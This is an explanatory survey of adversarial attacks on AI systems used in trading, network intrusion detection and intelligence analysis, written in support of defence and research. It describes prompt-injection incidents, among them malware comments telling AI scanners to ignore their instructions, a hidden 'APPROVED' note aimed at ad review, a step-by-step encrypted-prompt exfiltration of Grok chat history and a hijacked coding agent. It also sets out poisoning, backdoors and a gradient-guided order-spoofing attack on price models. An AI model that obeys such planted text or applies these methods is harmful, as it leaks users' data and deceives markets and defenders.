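# Adversarial attacks on AI used in trading, intrusion detection and intelligence analysis

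## Adversarial attacks and the three kinds of system they threaten

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail by choosing its inputs. The attacker does not need to break into the computer that runs the system. Sending an email, placing an order on a stock exchange or putting up a web page can be enough, if the system takes it as input. The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, date some of its early results to 2004, when researchers showed that simple spam filters were vulnerable to such attacks. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to make misleading inputs for neural networks, and the literature has since grown to many thousands of papers.

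Adversarial fragility is the tendency of a system that does well on ordinary inputs to fail on inputs an opponent has chosen. It matters most where opponents have money or secrets to gain and where the system acts before a person can check. Automated trading systems fit that description, as do network intrusion detection systems, which watch traffic and raise an alert when it looks like an attack. The tools that help intelligence analysts sift documents and images fit it less well, since a person usually reads the result, but their opponents are often states experienced in deception.

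### Random errors and errors an opponent looks for

Developers usually measure a model's error rate on a test set of inputs kept out of training. This rate is a fair guide to future performance as long as future inputs resemble the test set and nobody is choosing them to cause errors. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives an example of a failure that such testing would probably miss. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding any failure. Such a rare failure hardly matters when inputs arise by chance, but an opponent will search for the input that causes it, so the risk depends much more on how hard that search is than on how rare the input is.

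Muñoz-González and Lupu, of Imperial College London, describe two places where an attacker can look for a model's weaknesses. One is far from anything in the training data, where the model's behaviour can be quite unpredictable. The other is nearer the training data, in regions where the learned rule differs from the true one. Such regions always exist because training data never fully determine the true pattern. The researchers conclude that performance on a separate test set is no longer a valid way to judge a model once a smart adversary is involved. Even models that do very well on ordinary inputs can be vulnerable. Programs that play Go far better than any human have lost to opponents built to exploit their weaknesses.

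### What repeated attempts do to the odds

An attacker can usually try more than once. Suppose a filter misses 1% of attempts, and suppose the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. If *p* is the chance of success on each try and *n* the number of tries, then

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

A filter that stops 99% of attempts will probably fail against a patient attacker. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in *n* = 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. After 300 attempts it is about 95%.

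Real attempts are not independent, however, so repeating an attack helps less than the formula suggests, and learning from earlier attempts helps more. For example, the filter might miss 1% of attempts because it always misses one kind of attack in a hundred and always catches the rest. An attacker who repeats a blocked attack will fail every time, but one who finds the kind that the filter misses can get through repeatedly.

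The best public measurements of this come from tests of language models against prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input to give it new instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden line telling an AI assistant to forward a user's private messages. The security firm Gray Swan runs many of the tests. The table compares results for three models with the formula's predictions. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, now an old model, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

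| Model and attacker | Success per attempt | Attempts | Prediction if independent | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, earlier trained attacker | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% (18 of 40 scenarios) |
| Claude Fable 5.1, stronger trained attacker | 12.80% | 200 | over 99.9% | 90% (36 of 40 scenarios) |

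In every row the attacker did worse than independence would predict. The likely reason is that some scenarios are hard and others easy: the hard ones soak up attempt after attempt, while the easy ones fall many times over and push up the average. The last two rows show the opposite effect. Gray Swan trained the stronger attacker, itself an AI system, for longer and on more varied attacks. Its success rate per attempt was six times higher, and twice as many scenarios fell. (Both rows include an extra layer of software that screens incoming text, and in both tests the product passed most requests to an older Claude model, so they measure a whole product and not a single model.)

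These attackers practised on the same scenarios that Gray Swan then used to score them. Anthropic points out that a real attacker seldom knows the target so well, and that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed AI systems with millions of users. They report in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that even attackers who knew every component seldom succeeded on the first attempt. They therefore recommend that a system stop answering after several bad inputs. On the simple formula, a filter that misses 1% of attempts and locks an attacker out after five has about a 5% chance of letting something through.

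A lockout only works if the defender can recognise a failed attempt and tie it to the person who made it. This is fairly easy on a login page but much harder on an exchange, where an order meant to deceive looks like any other cancelled order.

### The adversarial example as a formula

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The mathematical version needs a few symbols. Let *f* be the model, *x* an ordinary input and *y* the correct answer. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. *D* measures how far an altered input *x′* is from the original, and ε is the largest change the attacker may make. The attacker then wants

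$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x' \,:\, D(x,x') \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x'), y\big)$$

In words: of all the inputs within the permitted distance of the original, pick the one on which the model does worst. If even that one leaves the answer correct, the model has withstood every attack within the limit on that input. Carlini and colleagues give the matching measure for a model as a whole, which averages this worst case over ordinary inputs:

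$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \,:\, D(x,x') \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x'), y\big)\Big]$$

Removing the "max" leaves ordinary testing. A few hundred samples give a decent estimate of an average, but computing the true maximum is usually infeasible, so researchers substitute the best attack they can find. If that attack is weak, the model looks stronger than it is. Many published defences were tested against weak attacks and later failed against better ones.

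*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) builds the same maximisation into training. An inner step searches for the most damaging version of each training input, and an outer step adjusts the model to keep the loss low even on those versions. Vassilev and colleagues count this method, called adversarial training, among the few defences that have remained effective, though it takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs.

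A simple example shows why small changes to an input can have a large effect. Suppose a detector reads 1,000 numbers, multiplies each by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results and raises an alert if the total is high enough. An attacker can shift each number by at most 0.01. Shifting every number by that amount in the direction that lowers the total reduces it by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.03, roughly one-thirtieth as much.

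An attacker can use a neural network's gradient to choose how to change an input. The gradient measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each input number. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step in the direction chosen from the gradient. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the input back within the limit on total change if it has gone past it.

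The limit ε is meant to keep the correct answer from changing. A photograph of a stop sign with slightly different pixels, for example, is still a photograph of a stop sign. The limit suits images but fits other domains poorly. Someone disguising malicious software needs the new file to do its job, not to resemble the old one, and a market manipulator is limited by money and legal risk. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-change setting is highly limited. They defend it on the ground that a model that fails there will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too, though one that passes may still fail elsewhere. Evtimov and colleagues are more critical, arguing that most real attackers cannot make tiny, precise changes to a model's input and do not have to keep their changes tiny.

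### Kinds of attack

That dispute is about the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. Without one, a claim that a system is secure can't be tested, because it is always possible to imagine an attacker powerful enough to defeat it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) adds the requirement that researchers who study a set of assumptions for the sake of security should give at least one realistic situation in which those assumptions hold. Much of the disagreement over attacks on trading and network defence is about whether anyone has met that requirement.

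Adversarial attacks fall into two broad families, depending on what the attacker can change. An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model while it is in use. A poisoning attack plants material in the data that a model learns from or looks things up in. Muñoz-González and Lupu give the example of a spam filter that retrains on recent mail. The attacker sends obvious spam stuffed with words that are common in honest email. The filter correctly marks it as spam, but at the next retraining it learns to treat those words as signs of spam and starts blocking genuine messages. A backdoor is a more targeted form of poisoning in which the attacker teaches the model to respond to a secret trigger. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

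Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, while a black-box attacker knows nothing about its internals but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Much of the literature studies "gray-box" attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge. Researchers test defences against white-box attacks because security engineers have long assumed that an opponent will eventually learn how a system works, and because a defence that survives a fully informed attacker should also survive one who knows less.

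Black-box attackers have two main ways to make up for what they do not know about the model. They can send it many inputs and work backwards from its outputs, which according to Vassilev and colleagues now typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries. Or they can mount a transfer attack, in which they build a substitute model, find an adversarial example that fools it, and use that example against the real target. This often works, and the usual explanation is that models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between answers. Transfer is especially important for trading and network defence because outsiders can rarely query those systems.

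A universal perturbation is one fixed alteration that fools a model on many different inputs. It suits an attacker who cannot know the input in advance, such as one altering a live stream of prices, because they can compute the perturbation beforehand.

Language models can also be attacked without mathematics. Prompt injection, described above, uses instructions, while information injection places false content without instructions where a model will treat it as evidence. Software can look for instructions, but false content is harder to detect because a false report of a factory closing, for example, reads just like a true one.

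Studies of all these attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack changes the system's decision as the study defines it. The rate can vary widely with what is counted. In Anthropic's test with the earlier attacker, it was 2.05% when counted by attempt and 45% when counted by scenario.

### How each system gets from input to decision

An automated trading system takes in a feed of recent trades and the order book, which is an exchange's public list of unfilled buy and sell orders, with prices and sizes. Some systems also use news, company filings and social media posts. Software turns this data into numbers, such as the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and a model uses them to make a forecast or decide directly whether to buy or sell. Ordinary code then checks the proposed order against limits on size and loss and sends it to the exchange.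 The whole process takes far less than a thousandth of a second at the fastest firms, and minutes or days at others. Outsiders normally cannot see the model or its forecasts, but they can add to its input data by publishing text or, if they have a trading account, by placing orders and withdrawing them. Placing and withdrawing orders to give a false impression of supply or demand is known as spoofing. Firms also retrain their models on recent data, so distorted prices can affect trading decisions months later. The system's own orders appear in the public feed, usually without a name attached, so an attacker who watches the feed can get some idea of whether the attack has worked.

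A network intrusion detection system groups packets, the small units in which data crosses a network, into flows, each roughly one conversation between two machines. It then computes a list of measurements for each flow, such as the length of its largest packet. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) distinguishes two detection methods. Signature-based detection compares traffic with known attack patterns, so it raises few false alarms but misses new attacks. Anomaly-based detection looks for departures from normal activity, which can catch new attacks but raises more false alarms. Machine learning has proved most attractive for this second method. The system alerts the network's staff or, in some installations, blocks the traffic automatically. An intruder controls the timing, size and contents of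 their own packets but does not directly control the measurements computed from them. This gap between problem space (the real packets) and feature space (the numbers a model takes as input) is a serious obstacle to many published attacks. An outsider also cannot normally see whether an alert went off. If a system retrains on recent traffic, an intruder can use a slower method, sending traffic that gradually changes what the system treats as normal.

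Intelligence agencies publish little about their tools, so only the general outline of an AI-assisted workflow is clear. Agencies first collect satellite images, intercepted messages, reports from human sources and a great deal of public text. Models then translate, transcribe, pick out objects in images and tag names and places. A search tool retrieves items that seem relevant to a question, and a language model may summarise them or draft an assessment. An analyst judges the draft against other sources and passes a conclusion to the decision-maker. The people under observation can interfere at the collection stage, since they control much of what there is to observe. They can paint a decoy, stage a conversation on a tapped phone line or publish a false document for an agency to collect. If the document enters an archive that a language model searches, it is a poisoning attack that can stay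 in place for years. Evtimov and colleagues encountered another risk in commercial systems that chain many models together. When one model lets a bad input through, the later models receive data they were never built to handle. The analyst may then see a clean summary with no trace of the doubtful item behind it.

### What "safety-critical" means for such systems

Engineers usually reserve the term "safety-critical" for systems whose failure can kill or injure, such as aircraft controls and pacemakers. Failures in trading and network defence rarely injure anyone directly, but these systems are safety-critical in a wider sense because a failure can cause large harm before a person can step in. A trading program can lose a firm's capital, or disrupt prices for everyone else, before a supervisor notices. A missed intrusion can harm services that rely on the network, such as a hospital or a power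 company, and the defenders may not learn of it for months.

Whether a system is safety-critical in this sense depends on more than speed. Intelligence work is slower, and an analyst reviews the model's output before anyone makes a decision, so a summarising tool used for a quarterly report does not qualify. Such a tool comes closer to being safety-critical when the decision is urgent or the analyst cannot practically check the sources behind a summary. A model that helps to pick military targets would be safety-critical even under the engineers' narrow definition.

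### Kinds of evidence

Incident reports are the only direct proof that somebody has attacked a working system. They are a poor guide to how often such attacks happen, because victims have reasons to keep quiet and unnoticed attacks go unreported.

Most of the numbers come from experiments. A successful attack in the laboratory shows that a weakness exists under the stated threat model, but not whether any real attacker has that much knowledge and access. A failed attack proves less, since a better one may exist. Results for Claude Fable 5.1 show how much depends on the attacker. When it was tested on coding tasks with a fixed set of attacks that people had written earlier against other models, only 0.3% of attempts succeeded within 15 tries. The stronger trained attacker, with 200 tries and practice on the test scenarios, succeeded in 36 of 40 coding scenarios even with additional screening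 switched on.

Simulations are most useful for markets, where nobody may run a harmful experiment on a real exchange. Researchers can use them to trace how deceiving one trader affects all the others, but the results depend heavily on how the researchers choose to make the simulated traders behave. Official warnings show what regulators and security agencies consider plausible, sometimes based on information they cannot publish.

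Reviewers assess whether the assumptions behind many experiments would hold outside the laboratory. elShehaby and Matrawy did this for attacks on intrusion detection published since 2022, and the title of their paper states their conclusion. Surveys of practitioners show what companies worry about and spend money on, but they are harder to interpret than they look. A security team that reports no adversarial attacks may have had none, or may be unable to tell one from an ordinary mistake.

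## Incident reports: where deployed AI already faces adversaries

Spam filters were among the first machine-learning systems with opponents who earned money by fooling them. The table lists six kinds of deployed system that now have such opponents.

| System | Who tries to fool it | What they gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spam and phishing filters | Bulk advertisers, fraudsters | Sales, passwords, card numbers |
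| Malware scanners | Criminal groups, state hackers | Control of other people's computers |
| Content moderation and ad review | Spammers, sellers of scam products | An audience for banned material |
| Payment-fraud detection | Thieves with stolen card details | Goods and cash |
| Face recognition at login | Identity thieves | Access in someone else's name |
| AI assistants that read outside text | Site owners, pranksters, thieves | Flattering summaries, payments, private data |

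The public evidence is much better for some of these than for others. Researchers have studied many thousands of real phishing pages, but banks publish very little about how thieves get past their fraud models.

### Spam and phishing filters

Spammers learned long ago to misspell the words that filters associate with spam. A person can still read "v1agra", but a filter that looks for whole words misses it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* presents an early study of this trick as a model for the field because the study started from what spammers were doing.

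Phishing pages imitate the login page of a bank or shop to collect passwords. A list of known bad addresses can't stop a page too new to be on it, so some security companies also use models that compare how pages look. A page that closely resembles PayPal's but sits at another address, for example, is flagged as a probable fake. Attackers try to keep the page convincing to people while making it look different to the model. Push Security's *Visual obfuscation*, part of the firm's catalogue of phishing techniques, describes ready-made kits that do this automatically. One of them, NakedPages, gives the page a new title each time it loads and keeps the text of the login form encoded until the victim's browser decodes it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) tested six detectors on more than 450,000 real phishing sites. A simpler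 change, leaving out the logo, defeats the detectors that need it to identify the imitated brand.

### "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"

None of these tricks needs any mathematics. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argued that this is typical, and that actual attackers got by with simple tactics while researchers published powerful algorithms for attacking models. The paper grew out of a 2022 research seminar where people from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess". The team, some of whom worked at Meta and at the antivirus company Norton, first searched the public AI Incident Database and found no real incident involving adversarial examples computed from gradients. They then turned to three case studies.

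One incident report concerns a commercial phishing detector built on deep learning. In July 2022 alone, it gave uncertain scores to about 9,000 phishing pages, the vast majority of them unlike anything in its training data. The report attributes most of the detector's failures to ordinary changes in web pages that its developers could not have predicted, but it also identifies 100 pages that seemed to use deliberate tricks. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), which reused these 100 pages, mentions blurred logos and patterned backgrounds, techniques that are decades old but still worked.

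*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how a detector of this type sorts pages at a company referred to as Sigma. The detector classifies pages with high scores as phishing and pages with low scores as harmless. Pages in between reach the user but also go into a queue for a human analyst. A fake good enough to get a low score would therefore never enter the queue. If some attackers were using gradients well, their pages are the ones most likely to be missing from the sample of 9,000.

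A phishing page that gets past the filter still has to convince a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people pages that had got past Sigma's detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled most participants, including IT experts, while others fooled few. Yuan and colleagues told their 470 participants what to look for, and the participants spotted real evasive pages more often than ordinary phishing pages. So a trick that evades a detector can make the page less convincing to its victim, and a study that counts only what gets past the filter may overstate the harm. The size of a change also seems to be a poor guide to whether people will notice it. On pages that Yuan and colleagues had altered themselves, participants noticed added typing errors more than a new background image, which changes far more of the page.

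Another case study describes Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques. The top layers block attacks that arrive in bulk, including the repeated probing on which many black-box attacks depend. Few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. Spammers have to get past all four layers, and because the system delays its response, they have trouble telling what stopped them or whether a model was involved. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, only a small portion of malicious activity gets through, and only with huge effort. The case study is good evidence of how a large company defends itself, but it includes less about what spammers tried.

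The remaining case is a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector in a black-box attack, using as few queries as possible. Among the leading teams, the winners used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied entirely on their existing knowledge of the subject. Researchers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries, but the contest suggests that the attacker's time can matter more. This is only indirect evidence of what criminals do, because the attackers were contestants.

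Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed the 1,549 papers accepted by four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. They classed 88 as adversarial machine learning, of which 78 considered only deep learning. Just three gave any cost in money, and none counted the value of people's time. Only half released their code. Even basic terms varied in meaning. In one paper a "black-box" attacker had no data to practise on, while in another the attacker already had models trained for the same task. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend that researchers start from the whole system an attacker would face, not just the model, and from what the attack would cost.

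This evidence supports a more modest claim than the paper's title. Only the phishing detector provides direct evidence of what criminals do, but a finished web page rarely reveals how it was made. The paper's conference poster concedes that real attackers may compute gradients after all, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

Capable attackers also use simple tactics. *Facebook Immune System*, an older account of the platform's defences by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes well-funded attackers with full-time skilled staff, hijacked accounts and access to worldwide networks of infected computers. Such attackers presumably use simple methods because those methods work. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security firm Sophos, who thinks the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no shared feature to give them away, rather than computing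 an adversarial example.

Later papers have repeated the finding more than they have tested it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, still notes the lack of evidence that any real intruder has used gradients, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients can make random changes, test them and keep whichever works best. A weakness that researchers find with gradients may therefore be dangerous even if attackers never use gradients themselves.

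### Malware scanners

In 2019 researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber demonstrated a well-known attack on a commercial malware scanner made by Cylance, which used a model to score each file. The attack also relied on careful inspection, and was a demonstration rather than a crime. The researchers took the scanner apart and found that the model was strongly biased towards a particular computer game. Adding text from the game to the end of a malicious program did not change what the program did, but usually moved its score to the safe side. This worked on nearly 90% of 384 malicious programs, so in effect the researchers had found a universal perturbation by hand. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) includes the case in its survey of published attacks as "Good Strings".

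Language models have given malware authors a more direct option. Some scanners now pass a suspicious file to a language model and instruct it to act as a malware analyst and decide whether the file is dangerous. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* explains that the model reads the instruction and the file as one run of text and cannot dependably tell where the instruction stops, so words inside the file can pass for new instructions. JFrog, which sells software security tools, examined a malicious file that opened with a long passage of plain English addressed to the model. The passage was followed by a huge scrambled string for the program to decode and run, which models are good at flagging.

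In an early example, someone uploaded a package to npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, in February 2024. The package posed as an add-on to a popular programming tool and contained an instruction to "forget everything you know" and accept that the code was legitimate. It had been downloaded 18,988 times by the time The Hacker News (2025) reported on it. Koi Security analysed the package and found that its only function was to steal data. Two ordinary failures probably helped the thief more than the message did. Vulnerability databases had flagged version 1.1.6 but not later versions, so a developer who installed 1.2.1 got no warning, and npm had not removed any version, including the flagged one.

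Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes another malicious program, found in June 2025, that contained a message telling any AI model reading it to ignore its previous instructions. The program looked like a prototype, and the message failed against some of the language models Check Point tested.

A year later the technique had turned up in live campaigns. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reports on one called Hades, which targets packages used in science and machine learning. Comments in the code tell the AI scanner that it has no safety rules, then bring up biological and nuclear weapons, apparently to make the model refuse before it reaches the malicious part. That helps the attacker only if the scanner treats a refusal as a pass. If it sent every refusal to a human analyst, the text would draw attention to the package.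 Defenders caught these packages. WinBuzzer's *PyPI Malware Wave Exposes Weak AI Malware Scanner Boundary* (2026) counts 23 newly identified package versions in the wider wave of attacks, on top of an earlier 37. Traditional pattern matching and checks on what a program does still apply to them.

It is hard to tell how often this kind of text has worked, because every known sample was caught. Malware writers may include it because it takes only a few lines and might help.

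### Ad review, payments and identity checks

Scammers have tried the same approach on automated ad review. In December 2025 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a web page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and made-up comments. The page contained a hidden note for an AI reviewer, which repeated the word "APPROVED" and claimed that a compliance team had already checked the ad. In *Fooling AI Agents*, Unit 42 presents this scammer's attempt as the first real-world bypass of AI ad review, but acknowledges that it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker.

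The best-known tactic in payment fraud is card testing. A thief makes a tiny purchase with each stolen card number to see which ones still work, then tries larger purchases on those. Each approval or refusal also gives the thief some idea of which purchases the fraud model will allow. In adversarial machine learning, this is a black-box attack with immediate feedback. Facebook's slow, layered spam detector keeps attackers from getting such immediate feedback.

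A clearer case of theft involves face recognition. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records that two people in China got past the face check of a local tax system in a scheme that began in 2018. They bought photographs of other people's faces, turned them into moving video and fed the video to the login software in place of a live camera feed. They then used a shell company to issue false invoices, and the catalogue puts the proceeds at $77 million. The face recognition model may have worked correctly, since the video did show the account holder's face. The check failed because it assumed that a living person was in front of the camera.

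### Prompt injection against assistants and agents

AI assistants read web pages, emails and files for their users, so anyone who can write one of these can try to give the assistant instructions, an attack called prompt injection. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for such attempts in Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. The researchers searched for phrases such as "if you are an AI", had a language model sort the hits, and then reviewed the results by hand. Much of the text they found was harmless writing about prompt injection. Most of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or efforts to shape AI summaries or keep AI systems away. One site tried to send AI systems to a page that never finishes loading.

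A small number of sites tried to steal data, and several tried to delete the user's files. These attempts were crude, and the researchers saw little use of the more advanced methods published in 2025. The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not give the page counts, so the growth may have started from a very small base. However, the archive leaves out most social media, and the search could only find phrases that the researchers thought to look for.

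Unit 42's figures, from its own monitoring of the web, look more alarming. Destroying data accounts for 14.2% of attackers' aims, second to making the model produce irrelevant output, at 28.6%. But Unit 42 grades attacks by intent because it has little information on which ones succeed, so a clumsy command to delete everything counts as critical whether or not any assistant would obey it. The methods were as simple as Apruzzese and colleagues would have predicted. One hidden message told the model to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Social engineering, such as posing as an administrator, made up 85.2% of the techniques for overcoming a model's safeguards, and 37.8% of the injections were in plain view on the page.

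Other security companies have found attempts with a clearer criminal purpose. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* analyses examples from live sites, some aimed at financial fraud and others at stealing the keys that programs use to access online services. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes malicious sites that pose as legitimate services. The sites use hidden text to try to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments, according to a news report of the same title (Mascellino, 2026).

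The most useful account of actual harm comes from a victim. CodingEagles' *Post-mortem* (2026) describes how a malicious npm package used prompt injection to take over a software team's AI coding agent and spread harmful code to at least eight projects. The attackers had disguised the code in several layers, including a shuffle that the program reversed when it ran. The team links the package to a campaign called PolinRider and, through it, to North Korea. Coding agents make attractive targets because they routinely read unfamiliar files and often have permission to edit code and run commands, so an attacker can do much more with one than with an assistant that can only summarise a page.

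Researchers' demonstrations are a good deal more sophisticated than most of what criminals have left on the web. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes an attack on Elon Musk's Grok assistant that hides its instructions by encrypting them:

1. A user asks Grok to summarise a web page that contains encrypted text and the key to it.
2. Grok decrypts the text in the isolated space where it runs code, and finds instructions there.
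3. The instructions tell it to construct another "key", which in fact consists of the user's chat history.
4. Grok sends this "key" to a web address that the attacker controls.

A safety filter that checks the page beforehand does not decrypt the text, so it processes only meaningless characters. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that Grok was still leaking data in August, although the researchers had disclosed the flaw in June. It also reports that a similar attack in the same week extracted a password from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July.

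Criminals may be catching up. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that they were developing their own tools. Google does not expect a permanent fix for indirect prompt injection, according to *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026).

The argument that attackers use simple tactics has therefore held up since 2023, but it has become less reassuring. Writing to a model in plain English is about as simple as an attack can be, and some models that read such text can now spend money or change files.

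### What incident reports leave out

Successful evasion is hard to detect. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) examines messages that got past every layer of security at five companies over ten months. It covers only messages that recipients recognised and reported, so it misses any that got past the filters and also fooled the recipient.

This affects comparisons between kinds of attack as well as totals. If *N* is the number of attacks of one kind, *d* the share that defenders recognise and *r* the share of those that they make public, then

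$$\text{published cases} = N \times d \times r$$

The absence of gradient-based attacks from incident databases is weak evidence that nobody uses them, because sophisticated attacks may be harder to recognise. Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals carry out 1,000 crude attacks and 100 sophisticated ones, and that defenders recognise 20% of the crude attacks but only 1% of the sophisticated ones. If defenders published 5% of what they recognised, the public record would contain about ten crude attacks and, most likely, no sophisticated ones (the expected number is 0.05).

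Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Draganovic and colleagues had to sign a confidentiality agreement to get Sigma's data, and Sigma is a pseudonym. Others may not know what to look for. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. Many firms that do publish sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to make attempts sound serious.

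Public lists can distort the picture in the other direction by mixing crimes with research. One entry in a list called *awesome ai agent attacks* covers the theft of an estimated $12 million in cryptocurrency in early 2026. The thieves used AI tools to help write malware and build fake company websites, but their victims were software developers lured with false job offers. Another entry covers Google's study of the web, under a heading about a 32% rise in pages containing prompt injection. Google's figure covered only the malicious ones, and its study identified no victims. Anyone who measured attacks on AI by the number of entries would count both.

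## Experiments on models that predict prices

Stock exchanges are an unusual setting for adversarial attacks because they give outsiders a legitimate way to change a model's input. Anyone with a trading account can place an order, and the exchange promptly sends the updated order book to every trader who subscribes. An offer to sell 100 shares at $9.03 reaches every model reading the book exactly as it was placed, whereas a sticker put on a stop sign to fool a model may fail from other angles or in other light.

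Most entries in the book are limit orders. A limit order to buy sets the highest price the trader will pay, and a limit order to sell sets the lowest price the trader will accept. An unmatched order stays in the book until someone trades with it or its owner cancels it. The highest buying price in the book is the best bid, the lowest selling price is the best offer, and the mid-price is halfway between them. The book also shows the size at each price, which is the total number of shares.

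Orders far from the best prices rarely trade, so a trader can display them at little cost. These orders can still affect forecasts, because traders treat the balance between waiting buyers and sellers as a clue to the next price move. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) describes a common measure of this balance, which is the size at the best bid minus the size at the best offer, divided by their sum. If 3,000 shares are bid for and 1,000 are offered at those prices, the measure is 0.5, which suggests the price will rise.

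### Turning orders into an attack

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) tested how far a few added orders could mislead a price forecast. They used Nasdaq order book snapshots for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019, taken every hundredth of a second during the first hour of trading. For each stock, they trained models on 16 days of data and tested them on another four.

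A snapshot lists the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices, each with its size. The researchers reduced these 40 numbers to one, the size-weighted average (SWA):

$$\text{SWA} = \frac{p_1 s_1 + p_2 s_2 + \dots + p_{20} s_{20}}{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_{20}}$$

Here *p* is a price and *s* is the size at that price. Prices 1 to 10 are buying prices, and prices 11 to 20 are selling prices. Suppose the whole order book contains bids for 1,000 shares at $9.00 and offers of 1,000 shares at $9.01. The average is $9.005. If someone offers another 1,000 shares at $9.01, the average rises to 27,020 ÷ 3,000, or about $9.0067, even though no shares have traded.

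An order's effect on the average depends on how far its price is from the average, as well as on its size. Adding *n* shares at price *p* to a book with total size *T* and average *A* moves the average by *n*(*p* − *A*) ÷ (*T* + *n*). If the extra 1,000 shares in the example are offered at $9.10, the average rises to about $9.0367, a shift 19 times as large. So the orders least likely to trade have the most influence on this input.

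Each model receives one minute of these averages, which is 6,000 numbers. It forecasts whether the average ten seconds later will have risen past one threshold, fallen past another or stayed between them. The researchers set the thresholds so that a third of the training cases fell in the middle class. They tested a linear model, which multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results; a plain neural network with four hidden layers; and an LSTM, a kind of neural network built for sequences.

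The attacker may only add orders, in whole shares, at the prices already among the ten best on either side. Because the data are historical, a simulation has to work out what the book would have looked like with those orders in it. The attack runs as follows:

1. The simulation adds the attacker's orders to the snapshots at which the attacker places them.
2. It carries each order forward into every later snapshot that includes the same price.
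3. When the historical record shows a trade at that price, the simulation treats the attacker's order as filled and removes it.
4. It recalculates the averages and feeds them to the model.
5. The attacker uses the gradient to find which extra orders would increase the model's error most, adds them and repeats the process.

The search stops when the forecast becomes wrong, when the orders' total value passes $100,000, or after 200 rounds. An attacker may therefore need up to about $100,000 in capital, but the average loss was under $1, not counting fees, because few of the orders trade within a minute and prices fall about as often as they rise.

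### What the orders did to the forecasts

The table gives results for the two kinds of neural network. The random orders were worth more than $2 million in every case.

| Stock and model | Normal accuracy | Change with random orders (points) | Change with chosen orders (points) | Average value of chosen orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ford, plain network | 36.56% | −3.44 | −29.34 | $24,055 |
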